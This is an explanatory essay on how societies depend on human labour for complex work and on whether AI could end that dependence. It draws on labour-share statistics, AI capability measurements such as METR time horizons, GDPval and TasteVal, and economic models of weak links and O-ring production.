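# Why economies, organisations and states depend on human labour for complex work, and how AI could end that dependence

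## What it means for a society to depend on human labour

A society depends on human labour when it would produce much less or function much worse if people stopped working and nothing else could replace them at a bearable cost. Every society so far has depended on human labour in this sense. People grow and move the food, run the power stations, treat the sick, collect the taxes and decide what to do when something unforeseen happens, and no machine has ever been able to do much of that work. Economists, historians and political scientists have traced many features of society to this dependence, including how most households get their income, how governments raise money and how much bargaining power workers have. With artificial intelligence (AI), how long the dependence will last has become a practical question.

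### Tasks, labour and capital

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks, the pieces of work needed to get a good or service to anyone. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a smartphone in *Tasks at work*. Someone or something has to design the phone, make its microchip, battery, camera and sensors, assemble them, check the result, manage the stock, and advertise, transport and sell the phone. Each task goes either to labour, meaning people's physical or mental work, or to capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and other lasting equipment that producers use. Many tasks could go to either. For example, craft workers, low-skill workers, robots, or people working alongside computerised equipment can all assemble a phone, and the choice between them depends on what the technology allows and what each option costs.

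The wage is the price of labour, what an employer pays for an hour or a month of it. Add up all such pay, including benefits, divide by the country's income, and the result is the labour share:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ total income

Rearranging the formula shows that hourly pay equals the labour share times income per hour worked. Pay therefore grows as fast as productivity (output per hour) when the labour share is constant, and more slowly when it falls.

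In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put labour's share of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) at about 60 percent and consumer spending's share at about 70 percent. On their reading, the modern economy is mostly people making things for other people. The two shares are linked, since consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do work that somebody will pay for.

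Household spending accounted for 67.6 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). This share has varied more than the word "stable" suggests. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, an annual series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, starts at 74 percent in 1929, reaches 81.8 percent in the Depression year of 1932, drops to 48.4 percent in 1944 and then stays close to 60 percent from 1951 to 1980. In 1944 less than half of output went to consumers, yet the war economy could hardly have run without its workers, which shows that an economy can need people more as workers than as customers.

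The labour share is harder to measure. The series behind the 60 percent figure, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, stood at about 63 to 64 percent in the early 1950s. The official American measure is lower and covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release puts it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Employees' pay and benefits alone, a narrower measure, came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Kıvanç's *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (2026) reports International Labour Organization figures of 55.8 percent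 for the United States, about 53 percent for the world, 71.1 percent for Switzerland and 27.5 percent for Qatar.

Much of the disagreement is about how to count the income of the self-employed. A plumber who owns a van earns partly from the plumbing and partly from the van, but the accounts show only the total, so statisticians have to assume a split, as Giandrea and Sprague (2017) explain in the Bureau's journal. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, made the assumption least favourable to labour by counting all of this income as a return on capital. Capital's share still came to only 31.7 percent of net income (income after allowing for the wear on buildings and machines). So a headline that workers get less than half does not mean that owners of capital get the rest. Sixty percent is a fair round number for labour's share over the long run, but somewhat high for 2026.

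### What would stop

Both labour share figures measure what people receive for their work, which can be very different from how much output depends on it. If every American stopped working tomorrow, nearly all output would be lost, rather than 53 or 60 percent, because the machines that generate the remaining income need people to run, supply and mend them.

If the whole staff of a large hospital walked out at noon, the hospital would be treating no one by the evening, even though its building, scanners and stock of drugs were intact. The lights would stay on, the ventilators would keep pumping and the drips would run until the bags were empty, but no operations could start and those under way would stop. Nobody would respond to alarms on the wards. If an ambulance brought in a confused patient who could not explain what was wrong, nobody would be there to decide whether to treat that patient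 before one with chest pain. By the evening there would also be no clean instruments or meals.

That satisfies the first half of the definition, the sharp fall. The second half concerns replacements. Agency nurses would not count, because they are people too, and nurses as a group may be irreplaceable even if any one of them can be replaced. A machine that could do the ward round at a hundred times a nurse's pay would not count either, because no hospital could afford to run on it. Dependence comes in degrees, and it shrinks as the cost of the alternative falls. It can also end before anyone loses a job. A hospital would stop depending on its nurses as soon as an adequate, affordable substitute came on the market, even if it kept all of them for another ten years. Employment figures can therefore stay high for some time after dependence has ended.

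An institution can use human labour without depending on it. A hospital may pay an attendant to take money in its car park, but a barrier with a card reader could do the job. People can also matter greatly to an institution that would function without them. Patients may treasure a volunteer who sits with them in the afternoons, but their treatment would continue if the volunteer left. Rules create a more awkward case. Suppose the law requires a pharmacist to sign for every prescription, and software comes to check doses just as well. If the pharmacists left, dispensing would stop, just as it would if the hospital truly depended on them, but only because of a law that a legislature could change. Preferences and rules may protect a great many jobs, but only for as long as customers and lawmakers choose, whereas a hospital that truly depends on its staff cannot choose to do without them.

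### The assumption that only people can do complex work

Much of what happens in a hospital does not require a person. A boiler can heat the water, for example. The need for people comes from two premises together.

1. Some of the work that the hospital cannot do without is complex, which means that nobody can specify it fully in advance and that it calls for judgement, context or coordination with others.
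2. Only people can do complex work.

The hospital therefore cannot do without people, and the same argument applies to the economy and the government. The first premise is about the world, where patients will presumably keep arriving with unexpected combinations of complaints. The second is about the machines available at a given date, and this is the premise that AI puts in doubt. It held for so long partly because of tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot write down as complete instructions. Institutions developed around this premise, though hardly anyone needed to state it.

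In production, a society depends on human labour wherever expensive equipment is useless without a person. A scanner can image a breathless patient's lungs and a laboratory machine can count the blood cells, but the hospital gets nothing from the scanner until someone combines these results with what the patient said and decides on a treatment.

Firms depend on human labour in a less obvious way. A nurse's employment contract sets out a post, a wage and hours, but leaves open most of what the nurse will do each day, because the hospital cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong on a ward. The hospital is paying for the nurse's availability and judgement. Supervision, training and promotion make sense as ways of managing people whose work nobody could write out as instructions.

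The public budget also depends on human labour. Part of the nurse's pay goes to the government in income tax and social contributions, and more goes in consumption taxes when the nurse shops. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on work bring in roughly half of a typical government's tax revenue and taxes on consumption another 30 percent, according to an *Economist* column that Mint carried. A finance ministry that relies on those revenues to plan pensions decades ahead is assuming that employers will still need people.

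The state needs people to act for it as well as to fund it. A health ministry can issue a rule about infection control, but an inspector has to visit the wards and judge whether staff are following it, and a court may have to hear the hospital's appeal. If officials, judges and police officers all stopped working, the minister's orders would not be carried out. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function, an effect they call implicit alignment.

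### Why earlier machines left the assumption standing

Two centuries of mechanisation did not disturb the second premise, because machines took over narrow tasks. Kulveit and colleagues give weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic as examples. The calculator is their clearest one, since a person still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant. Computers extended this pattern to offices. Autor and co-authors argued in 2003, as summarised by Acemoglu and colleagues, that computers could replace people in routine work because a programmer could turn it into step-by-step instructions. Computers also made people more useful if their work involved problem-solving and complicated communication, which was hard to reduce to such instructions. Hospitals likewise still needed nurses on the wards after machines took over the laundry and much of the blood counting, and software took over the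 filing.

People moved to the tasks that remained, and to tasks that had not existed before. Acemoglu and colleagues treat automation and the creation of new tasks as separate forces. Automation shifts tasks from labour to capital, which in their model always lowers labour's share of income and can lower the real wages of the workers it displaces. New tasks for people, such as computer-assisted design or programming, raise both wages and labour's share. An economy can automate for a very long time without displacing labour overall, provided that new tasks arrive fast enough to make up for those lost to automation.

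Labour and capital seem to have divided income in a steady ratio for most of the twentieth century. The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor observed this in the 1960s, and Mint puts the ratio at about two to one. The steadiness was surprising because, as Giandrea and Sprague recount, economists since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century had assumed that the labour share would vary with the quantity and quality of the other inputs to production, which had changed enormously.

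The economy as a whole continued to need human work as tasks were automated, but some workers were worse off for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born abroad, from 1980 to 2016. Where automation took over 10 percent of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours worked per person by 8.2 percent. Where new tasks added 10 percent to a group's work, its relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and its hours by 26 percent. These comparisons between groups don't show how technology affected the average wage, but they do show that the losses and gains often went to different people.

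The fall in the American labour share is weak evidence that the old pattern has already ended. The decline began in the 1970s, and the causes that Hindustan Times lists include cheap imports, the growth of a few very productive companies and weaker unions, as well as technology. Productivity has risen by 66 percent since the end of 2000 and real hourly pay by 25 percent. By the formula above, those figures would mean a labour share about a quarter lower, although part of the gap comes from the use of different inflation measures. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the divergence largely predate the AI boom. An economy can also pay people a smaller share of its income while needing them just as much, if they have lost bargaining power for other reasons.

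A better reason to expect a break is that AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including the more complex roles that earlier machines left people free to move into. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. AI systems can increasingly work out which calculation a problem calls for, as well as do it. New tasks would still appear, but machines might be able to do them from the start, in which case they would not replace the work people had lost to automation. The history of looms and calculators cannot settle whether this will happen, because no earlier machine could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work.

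That leaves three questions. Is the assumption failing, so that machines can do complex work well and cheaply enough to replace people? Which of the things that people have credited to the assumption, from wages and tax revenue to mass schooling and the vote, depend on it? If it fails, which of those would weaken, and which have other support?

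## What makes a task complex, and how much complex work AI now does

For most of their history, computers could not do complex work because somebody had to write out the steps first. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) traces machines that follow coded instructions back to the Jacquard loom of 1801. Such machines are no help with a task if nobody can specify the procedure, or if the facts they need emerge only when the work is being done.

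### Why written instructions run out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride. A nurse may likewise sense that a patient is getting worse while every reading is still normal, and be unable to say why. People mostly acquire such tacit knowledge through practice, so it never takes a form that a programmer could copy.

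Other knowledge is easy to put into words but never reaches the person who writes the instructions. Friedrich Hayek made this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), against economists who thought a central office could plan production. The office could collect statistics and scientific findings, but not "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week. Hayek gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. By the time a planner had gathered such facts, they would be out of date, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to whoever was on the spot. This argument for making decisions locally does not require the decision-maker to be human, which matters once software can read a ward's records as they change.

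In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane measured the limits of programming by sorting tasks into routine ones, which a programmer could spell out, and non-routine ones. Record-keeping and repetitive assembly are routine, while medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people are non-routine. Cleaning a building may be dull, but it is also non-routine because every room has different obstacles. Using data on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, they found that computerisation went together with less routine work and more non-routine cognitive work. These shifts could explain about 60 percent of the estimated rise in relative demand for university graduates between 1970 and 1998. But the line between the two categories depends on what programmers can do at the time, and the 2003 paper classed driving a car through city traffic as non-routine.

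In a work-to-rule protest, staff do exactly what their written instructions require and nothing more. The disruption this causes gives some idea of how much the instructions leave out. The political scientist James C. Scott describes several such protests in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Paris taxi drivers brought traffic to a standstill by obeying every article of the highway code. Workers at the machinery maker Caterpillar went back to the engineers' official procedures, which were slower than the methods they had worked out for themselves. Following the rules would have done no harm if they had captured the work. This evidence is imperfect, because some rules exist mainly to settle who is to blame after an accident, and everybody ignores them on an ordinary day. But knowing which rules to ignore, and when, is also an unwritten part of the job. Conventional software does only what its written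 instructions specify, so it has the same limitation as staff who work to rule.

### How a machine can learn what nobody can write down

Machine learning uses examples instead of instructions. Suppose a hospital wants software to estimate how urgently a new patient needs treatment.

1. Staff collect the records of past patients, showing what the hospital knew on arrival and how ill each patient turned out to be.
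2. Engineers set up a model, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are useless.
3. For each past patient, the computer compares the model's estimate with what actually happened and calculates the error.
4. The computer works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller: new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight).
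5. It repeats this over all the records many times, and engineers then test the model on patients whose records it has not seen.

Nobody has to explain to the model how to recognise a very ill patient. The skill ends up spread across the model's weights, where it is about as hard to put into words as it was in the nurse's head. A model that learns from what staff actually did can also pick up the shortcuts they stop using during a work-to-rule, as long as those shortcuts left some trace in the records.

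Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a reliable way to recognise a good answer, but not an example of one. A computer can run tests on a program or check a proof line by line, so reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

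Learning from examples may not give a model the kind of knowledge Hayek described. A model trained on every hospital record up to last year has no information about a scanner that broke this morning. Live access to records, messages and sensors would solve much of this, and a hospital could run a separate copy of the model for every ward. The model would still lack information that nobody records, such as a worry that a patient mentions only to a trusted nurse.

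Another difficulty is that training needs a target, and in many jobs part of the skill is working out what the target should be. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude for programming. Typically, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. The split in decisions may partly reflect the tool being built to wait for instructions, so it is only weak evidence that Claude could not have chosen sensible goals.

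Learning is also harder when nobody can readily tell a good result from a bad one. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and experts may disagree about it in the meantime. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It looked for pairs on which experienced researchers agreed, but estimates that researchers would still side with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time. Models can learn from human graders, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work, but how far they carry over has to be measured.

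### Software tasks and research work

The best-known measurements come from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a code editor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR later estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure.

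The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their absolute length. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

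Even if the 16-hour horizon were exact, it would not mean that an agent could stand in for a programmer for two days, since by definition the agent would fail at half of tasks that long. The tasks also lack much of what makes most jobs complex. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource.

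Estimates from ordinary research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should manage well over half of three-hour tasks, so the METR figures seem to overstate what agents can do in practice, although different models did the two sets of tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. Still, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is rapid progress.

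The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them and 25 percent in writing code for the systems that run finished models. One researcher may do all of these in a week. Success rates don't measure how easily a company can separate these tasks, and whether it could employ fewer researchers depends on that.

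### Professional documents and paid projects

OpenAI's GDPval test covers a much wider range of occupations. According to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), the full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that account for a large part of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took a person about seven hours each on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as at least as good as a professional's 83 percent of the time on a subset of 220 tasks.

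Stronger models have come out since, so 83 percent is probably an underestimate of what AI can now do on this test. The result is strong evidence that AI can produce a good legal memo or financial analysis once somebody has decided what the document is for and supplied the material. In many jobs, such decisions take up much of the day. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If a lawyer's contracts were slightly better than a colleague's four times out of five but left out an essential clause the fifth time, the firm could not let that lawyer work unsupervised.

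The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, sets a harder standard. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. That result predates all the 2026 models, so it doesn't show what AI does now. The contrast with GDPval is still instructive, because a project fails if any essential part fails, and a client has no use for a nearly finished animation. Passing would be closer to replacing the freelancer for that project, though the test leaves out winning the client and agreeing on what the client wants.

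### Judgement in AI research

A direct test of judgement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They gave models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as how to choose training data. Each participant could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill counted for nothing. Everyone had at most 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. The researchers took the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard, and scored models by how economically they used compute, the computing resources available for the work:

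compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it

If an expert needed 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, which don't account for speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

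These results are strong evidence against the idea that machines cannot exercise judgement at all. Opus 5.5 would also give a research group an affordable substitute for an expert in this part of the work, since an attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This is only part of research, however, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and made them easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. In a harder version of four problems, they hid the scoring method, since real research often lacks a known one. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted this version. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. Originality is harder to judge from this test. None of the 540 model submissions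 that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and worked with staff on most of the rest, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" is the second-highest level. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share Claude led was below 1 percent in February, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top level, where no person is involved.

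Unlike a test, this estimate covers real work, with its interruptions and unclear requests. But Anthropic produced the figure itself, from internal messages and documents that its models rated. It is also a share of work rather than of workers. If Claude leads a quarter of every researcher's tasks, the company may need just as many researchers, each getting more done.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining how AI affected the pace of the company's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly thanks to AI. Much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, and people remained in control. Staff with access to the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they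 would have been without AI, but such self-reports are a poor guide to how much faster a company moves. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Verifiable and open-ended work

In nearly all these measurements, AI does best where somebody can check the result. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides some support. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to the test. Some abilities continued to improve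 exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

There is good evidence for a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures and warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to verify. In TasteVal, however, hiding the scoring method reduced the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, so there is no sign there that the newer model depends more on a clear score. The question is hard to settle because open-ended tasks lack an agreed scoring method, which both slows learning on them and makes progress hard to measure.

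Driving shows that a machine can be better than people on average and still fail in situations almost anyone could handle. The driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Then several of them drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, 2026, although the company reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. A closure is the kind of temporary, local fact Hayek had in mind, and drivers understand without a written rule that they should stay behind a patrol car blocking the lanes.

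The crash figures are good evidence that Waymo does not need a driver in each car on ordinary trips. They do not show that it needs no people at all, because somebody still has to deal with the closed road. One person might be able to do that for many cars. Driving would then need far fewer people than it does now, but it would still depend on them.

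## Why one unautomated task can hold back the whole economy

Economists call a task like dealing with Waymo's closed road a weak link. While it remains scarce, it limits output, however cheap and plentiful the rest of the work becomes. A weak link can therefore keep people necessary long after machines have taken over most of the work. How much it limits output depends on how well doing more of the other tasks can make up for it.

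### How readily one task makes up for another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a hospital's laboratory tests become 10 percent cheaper relative to its doctors' time. If the hospital responds by using about 5 percent more tests per hour of doctors' time, the elasticity is about 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, because plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. They call them complements when it is below 1, as in this example, where a hospital short of doctors gains little from extra tests.

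The usual way to put this into a model is a production function with a constant elasticity. For two tasks it is:

Y = [a × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, a is the weight on the first task, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the harmonic mean of the two amounts:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

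Let X₁ be tests and X₂ be decisions about treatment, and start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. If machines raise the number of tests to 10 units while decisions stay at one, output rises to 1.82. With 1,000 units of tests, it rises to 1.998. More tests can never raise output above 2, so automating tests alone can't more than double what the hospital does.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and unlimited tests, output could rise eightfold if the elasticity were 0.75, but by only 19 percent if it were 0.2. If it were 1 or higher, there would be no ceiling.

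This calculation also keeps the number of decisions fixed. If everyone who used to run the tests could make treatment decisions instead, there would be two units of decisions and output could reach 4. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, allows this kind of free movement by default, and weak links slow growth more when workers are slow to move. Laboratory technicians would need years of training to become doctors, so free movement is an optimistic assumption for a hospital.

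### What unlimited software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that AI could well speed up economic growth, but that weak links, the tasks not yet automated, will probably delay most of the gain.

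Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens if some tasks become unlimited and nothing else changes:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP spent on those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 percent. The gain is small because people would use free software until more of it was worth nothing to them, while everything else would remain scarce.

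The result covers only the tasks that software does now. Much of AI's promise lies in taking over other tasks, and the result also leaves out any inventions that the extra software would help people make. Jones has also done the calculation for all cognitive labour. Replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent, assuming it makes up half of the economy's inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that figure for an elasticity of 0.2, and for an elasticity of 0.5 it gives a doubling of GDP.

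Other economic forecasts for AI differ widely for the same reason. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which the number of remote workers, including AI ones, grows a thousandfold. Output rises 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times if it is 0.5. Barnett based the elasticity on the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic. But that shift mostly showed that people could do some of the same tasks from home, not that more remote work can make up for a lack of nurses or builders.

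Jones and Tonetti have better evidence that the elasticity is low. Most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour as a whole of well under 1, and a review of many such studies found 0.3. The elasticity between individual tasks should be lower still, because the studies also count firms switching tasks from people to machines. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

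### When one bad step spoils the product

A weak link can be a task done badly as well as an input in short supply. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, failed in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which one such failure can ruin the whole product. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the average fraction of the product's full value that remains after a given worker does the task. The product's expected value is its full value multiplied by all these fractions. If a product needs ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.9, the expected value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent of the maximum. At 0.95 per task, it is about 60 percent. In this model, a firm cannot replace one good worker, such as a surgeon, by hiring two mediocre ones.

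Because the tasks multiply, improving one adds more value when the others are done well. Raising one task from 0.9 to 1 adds about 4 percentage points to the product's value when the other nine are at 0.9, but 10 points when they are perfect. Kremer used this to explain why the best workers tend to work at the same firms, and why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, though he acknowledged that these patterns could have other causes. Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. If machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

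*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) added the worker's time to this model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours between tasks, and does each one better with more time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the others. In Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who can spend less time on scheduling.

In a made-up example, a worker has six hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 3, and costs 20 units of output.

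1. With no machines, the worker spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
2. With one machine, the worker has three hours for each of the other two tasks. Output is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which leaves 7 after paying for the machine.
3. With two machines, the worker spends all six hours on the last task. Output is 3 × 3 × 6 = 54, which leaves 14.
4. With three machines and no worker, output is 27 and the machines cost 60.

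The firm would lose by buying one machine and gain by buying two. If the machines' quality were 2.8 instead of 3, it would buy none. A small improvement in the technology can therefore take a firm from automating none of the job to automating two thirds of it, which is why Gans and Goldfarb expect automation to come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They found that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a process if it also carries out the neighbouring steps. In their model, a firm can even gain by giving AI a step that a person does better, if the step falls in the middle of such a chain.

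The example also shows how automation can raise labour income. After paying for the machines, the firm has 14 to divide between its owner and the worker, up from 8. Without the worker, it would make a loss. The worker's share of the gain depends on how many other people could do the remaining task.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers will lose their jobs. These measures add up the risk to each task, so a job with nine automatable tasks out of ten appears to be 90 percent of the way to disappearing, even though the tenth task may have become more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Demand for scans might have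 grown anyway, so AI didn't necessarily raise their pay, but the example shows that a machine can be good at the best-known part of a job without replacing the person. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers to do worse, because a driverless car takes over all of their work. Radiologists are also safe only while their tasks stay together in one job, and employers may be able to regroup those tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

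Jones and Tonetti used a model with weak links to estimate how much automation had contributed to American growth. In their model, production always needs the same set of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Tilling a field with a satellite-guided tractor therefore counts as a new way of doing an old task.

Official industry data do not record which tasks machines have taken over or when, so researchers had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over a little under 2 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

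The key assumption is that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the other way round. People are slow at long calculations, for example, so these used up a lot of labour and were early candidates for automation. The assumption lets Jones and Tonetti calculate a minimum for how much faster machines have improved than people:

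productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for more workers and equipment. The baseline covers people getting better at individual tasks, plus everything else unrelated to machines. For private business since 1950, productivity growth in percent a year is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, where −0.1 is the baseline. People have hardly got better at individual tasks, while machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. So most productivity growth came from moving work from people to machines.

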